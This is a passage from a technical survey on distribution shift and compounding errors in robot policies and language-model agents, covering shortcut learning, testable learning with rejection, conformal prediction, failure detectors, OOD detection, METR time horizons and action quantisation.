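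| Hair colour, gender as shortcut | 92.4 / 91.2 | 50.5 / 69.4 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 95.2 / 98.3 | 78.3 / 90.8 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 51.1 / 62.8 | 27.5 / 35.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6 / 79.8 | 53.3 / 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better in every row of the last column, although the one for online comments lost almost 11 points on ordinary data.

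A toy problem from the same paper shows when the advantage disappears. One feature equals the label ($\pm1$) plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut is $B$ times the label in 90% of examples and $-B$ times the label in the rest. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, favours consistent features, whether or not they are shortcuts, because it weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. With plenty of data, the real feature contributes $2/\sigma^2$ to the score on average, and the shortcut contributes $1.6/0.36\approx4.4$, however large $B$ is. For $\sigma=0.15$ the real feature contributes 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. For $\sigma=0.6$ it contributes only 5.6, and the classifier misclassifies about 37% of the examples where the shortcut is misleading. Li and colleagues found that at this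 noise level the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and misleading examples.

These experiments involved no robots. A generative classifier has to evaluate the input once for every possible label, and diffusion models need many passes for each label. Li and colleagues consider this much computation impractical at present. Continuous motor commands also have no finite list of labels to try.

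Lian and colleagues apply a related idea to the instruction alone. They add a training term that rewards the policy when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the picture alone does. A policy that uses only the picture gets no reward from this term. The success rate in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with no new data and no extra computation when the robot runs. The test involves a large visual shift, but all four of its tasks are simple pick-and-place.

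### Better representations of what happens next

World action models may still learn shortcuts, even though predicting the next images requires some knowledge of how the scene works. *ST-WAM* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on pictures with a changed background, lighting or viewpoint. In 70.6% of the 180 predictions checked, the predicted video drifted back towards the look of the training data.

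Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' image codes, which preserve every visual detail. DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabelled images, produces codes that depend more on what the objects are doing. Using 290 sets of pictures, they tested whether the code for a visually altered picture was closer to the code for the original, which showed the same situation, than to the code for a picture from the end of the task. The original was closer in 95.2% of cases with DINOv3 and in 60.0% with the ordinary codes. Their model predicts both kinds of code during training, and also uses DINOv3 codes of recent frames when it chooses an action.

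Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 51.5% for a closely matched model to 72.8%, without training on any changed scenes. The gains were largest for image noise and moved cameras, at about 40 points each. Changes that are not purely visual also improved, with success rising from 44.5% to 60.1% for starting poses, from 68.9% to 79.3% for wording, and from 60.7% to 74.3% for layout. Detail still matters, since a version that predicted only the DINOv3 codes reached 39.7%.

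Wang and colleagues ran five tasks 30 times under each condition on a real arm. Average success rose from 64.7% to 79.3% in the normal setting, and from 25.8% to 61.5% when they changed the background, the lighting, the look of the objects, or all three. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues changed the starting pose or the wording on a real robot, so the evidence for gains under those two changes comes only from simulation.

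*Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) changes the representation of actions instead. Its policy first predicts a single token for the overall shape of a movement, then further tokens for the details. The paper reports 15% higher success than OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, and 29% higher than $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot with about 20 demonstrations per task.

Knowing before robot training which pretrained model will be robust would save a lot of computing time. In *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026) propose a test that needs only pictures. They measure how a visual change shifts a model's internal features, then calculate the share of the shift's squared length that is perpendicular to the directions in which normal scenes differ. If that share is high, a policy can discard the effect of the change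 without confusing one scene with another.

Across nine image and video models, this share ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and average success on the visual part of LIBERO-Plus after robot training ranged from 46.5% to 89.0%. The correlation between the two was about 0.91, or 0.76 without the models at the two extremes. Nine models are too few to establish that the geometry causes the robustness. Training one of the image models as a robot policy from random weights instead of pretrained ones lowered its success from 89.0% to 63.9%, so pretraining mattered, but it changes many things about a model besides this geometry.

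## Detecting a shift and declining to act

Most methods so far try to keep performance high after a shift. A system could instead recognise when its performance is no longer assured and stop, ask a person or refuse the job. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation do not rule this out, because they apply to learners that must always give an answer.

### Learners that may reject the new data

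Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It either rejects the target data or accepts them and returns a classification rule. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the rule's target error is at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

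Without completeness, a learner could succeed by rejecting everything. In the earlier street example, the learner has labels only for the odd-numbered houses, and it can now reject the even ones instead of guessing.

This version of soundness assumes that one rule in the class is right on both distributions. If none is, the limit becomes a constant times $\lambda$ (the lowest combined error of a single rule), plus $\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that a term of this order is unavoidable. In the spam-filter example, the new user gets the same mix of email as the old users, so the learner has to accept even though the new and old users disagree about newsletters.

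The simplest algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates, such as the average of $x_1^2x_3$ (degree 3). Suppose the source inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. Suppose also that the rule to learn is a halfspace, which gives one label on each side of a flat boundary. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Estimate the target moments up to degree $2k$, and reject if any of them is not close to the source moment.
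2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree $k$ to the source labels, which are 1 and −1.
3. Accept, and label each new input by the sign of the polynomial.

A one-dimensional example shows why matching moments helps. If two lines differ by $a$ in intercept and $b$ in slope, their average squared difference is $a^2+2ab\,\mathbb E[x]+b^2\,\mathbb E[x^2]$. This depends only on the first two moments of $x$, so if the source and target share those moments, the lines are as close on the target as on the source. The same holds for polynomials of degree $k$ if the moments match up to degree $2k$.

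A halfspace's label jumps at the boundary, so no polynomial can equal it everywhere. But for large enough $k$, one polynomial lies below the halfspace everywhere and another lies above it, with a small average squared gap between them on the source. Because the moments match, the gap stays small on the target and the fitted polynomial stays close to the lower one. The true label is always between the two, so the fitted polynomial is close to that label on most target inputs, even though the learner has seen no target labels.

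This takes time of order $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. If some halfspace labels both distributions correctly, a second algorithm needs only about $d^{\ln(1/\epsilon)}$. For $d=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is roughly 40,000 steps instead of $10^{200}$. The faster algorithm locates the boundary precisely from the source labels, then checks that few target inputs fall where the remaining candidate boundaries disagree. If nearly all source labels are the same, it can't locate the boundary, so it uses the low-degree moments of the target inputs to check that few of them lie far enough out to be on the other side.

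Completeness is a weak guarantee, since it allows a learner to reject any shift, including harmless ones. Rejecting the whole target set is also crude, because most plates in a new kitchen may be ordinary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that any efficient learner that rejects whole sets can be used to build an efficient one that rejects single inputs, when the learners assume nothing about the source distribution. When a learner rejects a set, it has found a difference between source and target inputs. The construction uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions, and it rejects new inputs from regions where source inputs are rare.

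The same result implies that, even for halfspaces, finding an efficient learner that assumes nothing about the source distribution would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so some assumption about that distribution is probably necessary. The problem becomes easy again for halfspaces if the learner can ask, before it sees the target data, for the labels of inputs it chooses.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the guarantee. The usual limit on target error is $\lambda$ plus the lowest source error in the class. With no shift and a best rule that is wrong 5% of the time, $\lambda$ is 10% and the limit is 15%. Stavropoulos instead looks for a rule $h$ whose disagreement with each rule $f$ in the class, measured on target inputs, is at most $f$'s source error plus $\epsilon$. Now take $f$ to be the rule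 whose source and target errors sum to $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most its disagreement with $f$ plus the target error of $f$, so it is at most $\lambda+\epsilon$, or about 10% in the example. The learner can check the condition on $h$ without target labels, but it still can't determine $\lambda$.

### How far this reaches towards neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from labels to numerical outputs, such as motor commands. If the algorithm accepts, the root-mean-square target error is at most the best source error of any network in the class, plus $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$. The algorithm uses a kernel, a function that compares inputs in a very large space of polynomial features without computing each feature. It builds a smaller set of features from source and target inputs together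 and rejects if the covariances of these features differ too much between source and target.

For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in the input dimension, the size of the outputs and $1/\epsilon$. This requires source inputs of bounded size whose polynomial features are not dominated by rare extreme values. The target inputs can have any distribution, but the target outputs must not be too extreme. Some such limit is necessary, and the learner can't check that it holds without target labels, although hardware usually limits motor commands.

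The running time grows steeply with network depth. For a network of depth $t$ with $k$ units in its first hidden layer and general Lipschitz activations, it includes a factor of about $2^{k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon}$. With ten units, depth three and $\epsilon=0.1$, the exponent is about 1,265, ignoring constants and logarithms. A foundation model has thousands of units per layer and dozens of layers. It also uses attention, which these network classes do not include. The algorithm trains its own predictor, so it cannot certify an existing VLA.

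Better algorithms may exist, but some limits apply to every algorithm. For convex sets under Gaussian inputs, Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner of this kind needs time exponential in $d$, whereas ordinary learning needs time exponential only in about $\sqrt d$.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction works with any trained model and returns a set of answers that contains the right one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The developer sets aside $n$ calibration examples and gives each a score, which is high when the right answer is implausible under the model. The threshold is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, which is the 90th for $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

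The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new example's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 lowest with probability at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces large sets.

A shift breaks this argument. Suppose night pictures make up 1% of a drone's calibration data, and its prediction sets contain the right answer for 90.9% of daytime pictures and no night pictures. The overall rate is then 90%, as promised. If 20% of the pictures the drone takes in use are night pictures, the rate falls to about 73%, and the procedure includes no check that would alert the operator.

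*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by the density ratio $w$ of its input. For a new input $x$, calibration example $i$ gets the weight

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_j w(x_j)}.$$

The method assigns the new input's weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, to an infinite score. The threshold is then the score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift.

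The correction needs enough relevant calibration data and the right density ratio, which developers usually have to estimate. With 100 calibration pictures, one of them taken at night, a new night picture gets a sixth of the total weight. That is more than $\alpha=0.1$, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the effect of weighting as a reduction in effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. If 10 of 1,000 calibration pictures show night scenes, the effective size is about 215.

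*JAWS* (2022) makes explicit that the theorem also excludes target inputs that could not have occurred in the source, such as pictures of a new kitchen. Another problem arises when a policy causes the shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the standard weights assume a target distribution that does not depend on the data already drawn. A robot that retrains on its own runs violates this assumption. Researchers have derived other weights for a single step of such feedback, but a long rollout contains thousands of steps.

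### Robots that ask for help

A robot can use a prediction set to decide when to ask for help. If the set contains a single action, the robot executes it. Otherwise, it asks. For example, if someone requests "the cup" and there are two cups on the counter, the set may contain an action for each cup. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied this rule to robots whose plans come from a language model. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended it to teams, where a robot can ask another robot or a person.

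If the robot acts without asking and the action is wrong, the set must have missed the right action. On data like the calibration data, this happens with probability at most $\alpha$ per decision. Over ten decisions with $\alpha=0.05$, however, the chance of at least one such error could be as high as 50% under this limit. Treating each whole task as one calibration example limits the chance of an error in the task directly. In a home unlike those in the calibration data, neither limit is guaranteed, and the robot may be confident about the wrong cup.

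Developers also use conformal prediction to decide when a VLA is failing. Like earlier multi-task detectors such as *SAFE* (2025), *FailureSpot* (2026) computes a failure score at every moment of a run. Its alarm threshold varies over time and is set using successful runs on tasks in the training data. The threshold limits false alarms if future runs resemble those runs, but it does not limit missed failures. The tests used unseen tasks, for which even the limit on false alarms is unproven.

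*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) measures how often such limits survive a change of task. Its detector, VLA-TuG, uses a VLA's internal features and sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures. On unseen tasks, these limits held in 86% of runs in the best case, against at most 21% for other detectors. This is a large improvement, but the limits still failed in at least 14% of runs. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which can help the robot choose a correction.

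An alarm is most useful if it comes before the robot fails. According to *ReAP* (2026), existing monitors combine signals such as unfamiliar observations, uncertainty about the next action, and a vision-language model's judgement of progress. ReAP also predicts the outcome of the proposed action, so it can estimate the risk before the robot moves.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detectors usually score each input using a trained classifier, without any examples of failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach is misconceived. Some detectors measure how far the classifier's internal features are from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. Neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

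Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A detector based on feature distance ranked a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%.

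Uncertainty is an unreliable sign of distribution shift. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure of the label even though the picture is familiar. It can also be confident about kinds of objects it has never seen. Across 14 image models, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution ones. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the thresholds accepted more than 92% of the examples in each of two out-of-distribution datasets.

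Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. A very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data did better. But on a hard test, even a classifier trained on that model's features, with examples of both kinds of picture, misranked more than 5% of random pairs containing one of each. Training a model to be unsure on a collection of outliers improved most detection scores, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, and by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects.

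That last result matters because an unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. A robot that handles dim light well should keep working at dusk, and a detector that stops it every evening makes it less useful. Conversely, the parcel robot that learned to sort by brightness was trained on both night pictures and the instruction "left", but not on the two together, and it confidently chooses the wrong bin. Detectors trained on actual failures, such as VLA-TuG, address the operator's question more directly, but they need recorded failures, and new kinds of failure may not resemble the recorded ones.

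### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer with a batch of unlabelled target data could try to predict a model's accuracy on the whole batch, which is easier than judging each input. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's validation accuracy. If the model gets 92% of validation examples right, the threshold is set so that 92% of them are above it. If only 80% of the target examples are above that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 80%. Another method predicts accuracy from how often different models agree on the target data.

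*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 target datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the correct order. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The last column counts the methods with a correlation above 0.7.

| Target data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7 (of 10) |
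|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

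The methods work best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies mostly used. They are unreliable for tissue images, where Miller and colleagues also found that source accuracy could not predict target accuracy. A hospital that needs to predict a model's accuracy on its own tissue images therefore cannot rely on either approach.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two rows to shortcuts. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women, for example, is confidently wrong about blond men, so its confidence can't be used to detect the error. The failures disappeared when the researchers split another dataset by object category, without a strong spurious correlation. Even a high rank correlation shows only which model is likely to be best, not whether it is accurate enough to use.

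### Whether the whole robot stays safe

Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge a shift by its effect on the whole robot. It may not matter if a drone's vision model misses an unfamiliar bird far away, but missing a nearby tree can cause a crash. Errors from a lasting cause such as darkness also tend to come in a row, and ten missed detections in a row can be harmful even when one is not. A monitor should therefore take into account what the robot is doing and use sensors that the model does not. For instance, a household robot could compare its planned grasp with one from a classical method and leave the object alone if they differ.

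In learning theory, rejecting an input carries no penalty, but a robot must always choose some action, and stopping is one of them. Suppose a drone's emergency landings cause an accident 2% of the time. Assuming equally serious accidents, the drone should land only if continuing is more dangerous than that, so it needs to estimate the risk of continuing, not just detect unfamiliar images. The landing also has to work under the conditions that triggered it. If fog has blinded the camera, the drone can't use it to check for a busy road below. Sinha and colleagues note that a fallback may need redundant parts or other sources of information, and that little research has examined how to certify monitors and fallbacks together in complex systems.

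Some robots cannot safely switch off. A humanoid that switches off its balance controller falls over, and a drone above a crowd cannot safely cut its motors. The designer can keep a simpler controller running that doesn't rely on the learned model, or restrict the robot to situations from which it can still reach a safe state. Lower speed also helps, because the robot needs less distance to stop. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop, and a monitor that takes one second to raise the alarm adds another 15. At half the speed, the total falls from 37.5 metres to about 13. If no speed or route leaves the drone a safe fallback, it can safely decline the flight only before take-off.

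## Which results carry over from robots to language models

Most theorems on compounding error come from robotics, but a language model that writes a long answer or edits a code base also acts in steps. The argument for applying the same theorems to it runs as follows:

1. A language model, like a cloned robot policy, learns from recorded sequences and then runs on its own output.
2. Its errors change what it receives as input next.
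3. Those errors persist unless something corrects them.
4. Therefore the limits and remedies known from robots also apply to language models.

The three premises are roughly true of many systems, but the conclusion is too strong. The worst limits depend on continuous actions, and some of the remedies depend on a physical stability that text lacks.

### Learning from recordings and from one's own attempts

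Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning, so the first premise describes pretraining well. It describes later training less well, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. This resembles DAgger, except that the model receives a score for the result instead of an expert's correction at each step. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), researchers proposed such training for text as early as 2015.

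Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes lead to further mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is an error in carrying out the steps.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect in the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without step-by-step reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. If accuracy had been constant, it would have had to be below about 95.5% per turn to produce this many failed runs, since $0.955^{15}\approx0.5$.

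To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with a correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose, which supports the second premise. The same effect appeared in more realistic agent benchmarks, including one for online shopping.

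The harm from a model's past errors depends on how strongly they raise its rate of new ones. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time when it has made no mistakes so far, and this rate rises by half the share of its earlier answers that were wrong. That share then settles near 2%. If the rate rose by nine tenths of the share, the share would settle near 10%.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models trained this way stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues suggest that the training may have taught these models to get the task right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text, or that the models may ignore their old answers because the software removes their earlier reasoning and they think about each turn afresh. Deleting old turns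 also helped models without such reasoning, so the result does not clearly show that training on a model's own attempts stops errors from compounding.

### Two kinds of exponential

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, it completes $H$ steps without error with probability $p^H$, which shrinks exponentially. Yann LeCun made a similar calculation in a 2023 talk, with a slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from it. The longest task that the model completes with probability $s$ has about

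$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For $s=0.5$, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task ten times longer.

In the exponential lower bounds for continuous control, an error grows at every step. If it grows by 5% per step, an initial error one tenth as large takes only about 47 more steps to reach the same size, since $1.05^{47}\approx10$, so better training helps much less.

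Those bounds do not carry over to text, because a language model can match a token exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors then grow at most polynomially with the horizon. The log-loss result can remove that growth, but its assumptions are too strong for it to guarantee that a particular chatbot's errors won't accumulate.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a rough check on how failures build up in long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents software tasks, records how long human experts take on them, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts those success rates.

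If failure struck at a constant rate per hour of human work, success would halve with each additional 50% horizon $T$. A task of length $t$ would succeed with probability $2^{-t/T}$, and the 80% horizon would be

$$\frac{\ln0.8}{\ln0.5}\,T\approx0.32\,T.$$

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Its time horizons were 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%, a ratio of at most 0.19. Compared with an agent that has a constant failure rate, it fails more often on short tasks or less often on long ones.

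These numbers are uncertain. METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then used. After METR (2026) enlarged that suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or longer, so few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. A true 50% horizon of 9.6 hours would fit a constant rate. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) also estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, and could not rule out 50% higher. With a 50% increase, the ratio would be at most 0.29.

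Evidence from many models is more persuasive. Toby Ord had himself proposed a constant failure rate, but gave it up in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes Hamilton's curve for success on a task of length $t$, which has the form

$$e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant for $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on for $k<1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, which gives a ratio of $0.32^{1/0.6}\approx0.15$. For the human testers, $k$ was about 0.37, which gives 0.05. A different curve fitted slightly better and gave an estimate about 20 times higher for the task length that agents complete 99% of the time, so the data provide little evidence about very reliable performance.

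A falling failure rate does not necessarily mean that agents recover from their mistakes, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within every task, but half of the tasks are of a harder kind, which it completes half the time at a length of 1 hour, and the rest are of an easier kind, which it completes half the time at 100 hours. Overall, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at about 44 minutes and 50% of the time at 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. Nearly all of its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

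METR's data show that the failure rate varies between tasks. It runs each task six times. An agent using GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all these tasks, all six runs would have the same result in at most about 7% of them. This is evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but it is compatible with errors compounding steadily within each task.

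### What takes the place of stability

Incremental stability requires a distance between states that shrinks by itself. A code base has no useful distance of this kind, because changing one character may have no effect or may stop the program from running. A wrong line of code also doesn't correct itself over time, as a displaced robot arm can. The third premise therefore holds more strictly for a code base than for many robots.

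Recoverability is a closer counterpart to stability. It is the condition in DAgger's guarantee that one wrong action does little harm if the expert then takes over. A bad edit does little harm under version control because the expert can restore the previous version. On a website, the back button may be enough to undo a wrong click, but a payment to the wrong person may be irreversible.

Foster and colleagues show that a condition similar to recoverability also helps plain cloning. When the expert's choices are random, as in text, and every step earns a reward, the condition reduces the number of demonstrations needed from order $H^2$ to order $H$.

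However, an agent usually works without an expert who takes over, so it must notice and repair its own mistakes. An invented example shows how repair can do the work of stability. At each step, an agent breaks a working program with probability $e$ and repairs a broken one with probability $r$. The probability $b_t$ that the program is broken at step $t$ then follows

$$b_{t+1}=e+(1-e-r)\,b_t.$$

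If one run starts with a working program and another with a broken one, the difference between their values of $b_t$ is multiplied by $1-e-r$ at every step, so the values converge, much as two runs of a stable system do. For $e=1\%$ and $r=20\%$, the program is broken about 4.8% of the time, however long the task. Without repairs, it has a 63% chance of being broken after 100 steps. Irreversible mistakes need a separate limit, since a 0.1% chance of one per step also adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 steps.

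The repair rate depends heavily on outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, cites a finding that without such feedback, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it, and sometimes make it worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues also found that asking models to verify their own answers did not completely remove the effect of earlier errors. The survey concludes that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the harness, the software around the model that catches failures and divides up the work, and less on the model itself. An interpreter or a set of tests can provide outside feedback, which is consistent with the large gains that Sharma, Thorat and Chopra saw when coding agents had a workspace.

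A text agent's harness can also delete a faulty record or restore an old copy of the files and start again, whereas a robot that has dropped a plate cannot undo the drop. Starting again only works if something detects the fault before the agent acts on the outside world.

METR measures time horizons on tasks that make it easier for agents to recover from mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work: software can score every task, none involves other agents, and very few are "punishing". An agent's horizon may therefore be much shorter where mistakes have serious consequences and feedback is poor.

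In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This suggests that agents will find it hard to notice their mistakes in such work, because no test can show that a research idea is poor. It doesn't show that errors accumulated, since a model may lack the judgement from the start.

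### Tokens for motor commands

Vision-language-action models connect robotics and language modelling, because many of them predict motor commands as tokens. A quantiser divides the possible commands into a finite number of groups, each with its own token, and the robot executes one representative command for each token. The simplest method, binning, divides the range of each coordinate of the command into equal intervals. If the intervals are 0.01 wide, executing the midpoint changes the coordinate by at most 0.005.

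Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, ask what this does to the discrete guarantee. The clone can now match the expert's token exactly, so training with logarithmic loss works as it does for text. But in the recordings, the next state followed from the expert's exact command, and in use it follows from the rounded one. More demonstrations do not remove this difference. For an expert who acts at random, Cao and Xie prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

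$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q,$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the quantiser's average error on the expert's actions. The first term is the discrete guarantee for a reward at every step. The second is the price of rounding. For $H=100$ and $\varepsilon_q=0.005$, it is of order 50, out of a possible reward of 100.

The theorem has two demanding assumptions. The system must be incrementally stable, so that the effects of rounding die out. The policy must also be smooth in a strong sense, meaning that a small change in the state must change the token probabilities only slightly. Cao and Xie show that a cloned policy can still compound errors exponentially if it is smooth only in the ordinary sense that the network's slope is limited. This agrees with the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues.

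The robot arm from the section on continuous control shows how discrete outputs, such as tokens, can hide instability. The arm follows $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, and the bad clone $u=0.2x+0.001$ pushes it ever further from rest. Suppose the clone's command is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.01. At $x=0$, the command 0.001 rounds to 0, so the arm stays still. If a bump moves the arm to $x=0.01$, the command is still 0 and the displacement dies out. After a bump to $x=0.03$, however, the command becomes 0.01, the arm drifts further out, and the commands grow until the motor reaches its limit. A test that starts at rest and has no bumps would give this clone a perfect score.

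Cao and Xie's theory gives a matching condition for deterministic experts. With binned commands, the $H^2$ term disappears if the expert reacts weakly enough to the state, relative to how strongly the state responds to the command. In this arm, a constant error in the command moves the arm by up to ten times that error, so the expert's slope, meaning the change in its command per unit change in the state, must be below 0.1. The bad clone's slope is 0.2.

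Some quantisers learn their representative commands from data instead of using equal intervals. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert in which a learned quantiser has a tiny average error on the expert's commands, yet the robot loses a constant share of its reward at every step, even with unlimited data. This happens because the quantiser can be far off for commands that the expert rarely uses, and the rounded policy drifts to states that require those commands. Cao and Xie recommend binning into equal intervals, especially for deterministic experts, because it limits the error for every command.

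Cao and Xie also propose a remedy that doesn't require a smooth policy. The learner fits a model of how the environment responds to each token, runs the clone inside that model, and executes the resulting commands without looking at the real states. The rounding term then falls from $H^2\varepsilon_q$ to $H\varepsilon_q$, or from order 50 to order 0.5 in the example. This is action chunking with the whole run as one chunk, so the robot can't react to surprises. An accurate model of a long run is also hard to learn, and they suggest using shorter stretches. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns each step's policy only from data up to that step loses reward of at least order $H(1/n+\varepsilon_q)$, so no such method can eliminate the loss from rounding in every case.

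These results are theoretical, and typical tasks may be easier. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with continuous commands, Foster and colleagues found that the clone's lost reward did not depend on the horizon. Still, when a policy outputs tokens, the discrete guarantee covers only the choice of token. The robot's behavior after it executes the token is still a continuous control problem, so a VLA's developer has to check stability as for any other policy.

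### Results and assumptions compared

The table applies the same test to the main results of this section and earlier ones. The last three columns are judgements about typical systems. Here, "chat model" means a model that answers in text without using tools.

| Result | Assumption | Robots | Chat models | Tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning loses at most $H^2\varepsilon$ | The clone can match the expert's actions exactly | Only with a finite list of actions | Holds | Holds |
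| Log-loss bound without the horizon | Exact matches are possible, the policy class contains the expert, training finds the best fit, and total reward has a limit | Fails for continuous commands | Holds in part, since the fit is imperfect and later training is not imitation | Holds in part, for the same reasons |
| Errors grow exponentially in the worst case | Actions are continuous, the learner does not know the system, and either the clone is simple or the system may be unstable | Can hold, but nobody knows how often | Fails | Fails, unless the agent sends continuous commands |
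| Chunking prevents exponential growth | The system shrinks errors by itself | Holds for some systems | Fails, since wrong words stay in the text | Usually fails, since wrong edits stay until something repairs them |
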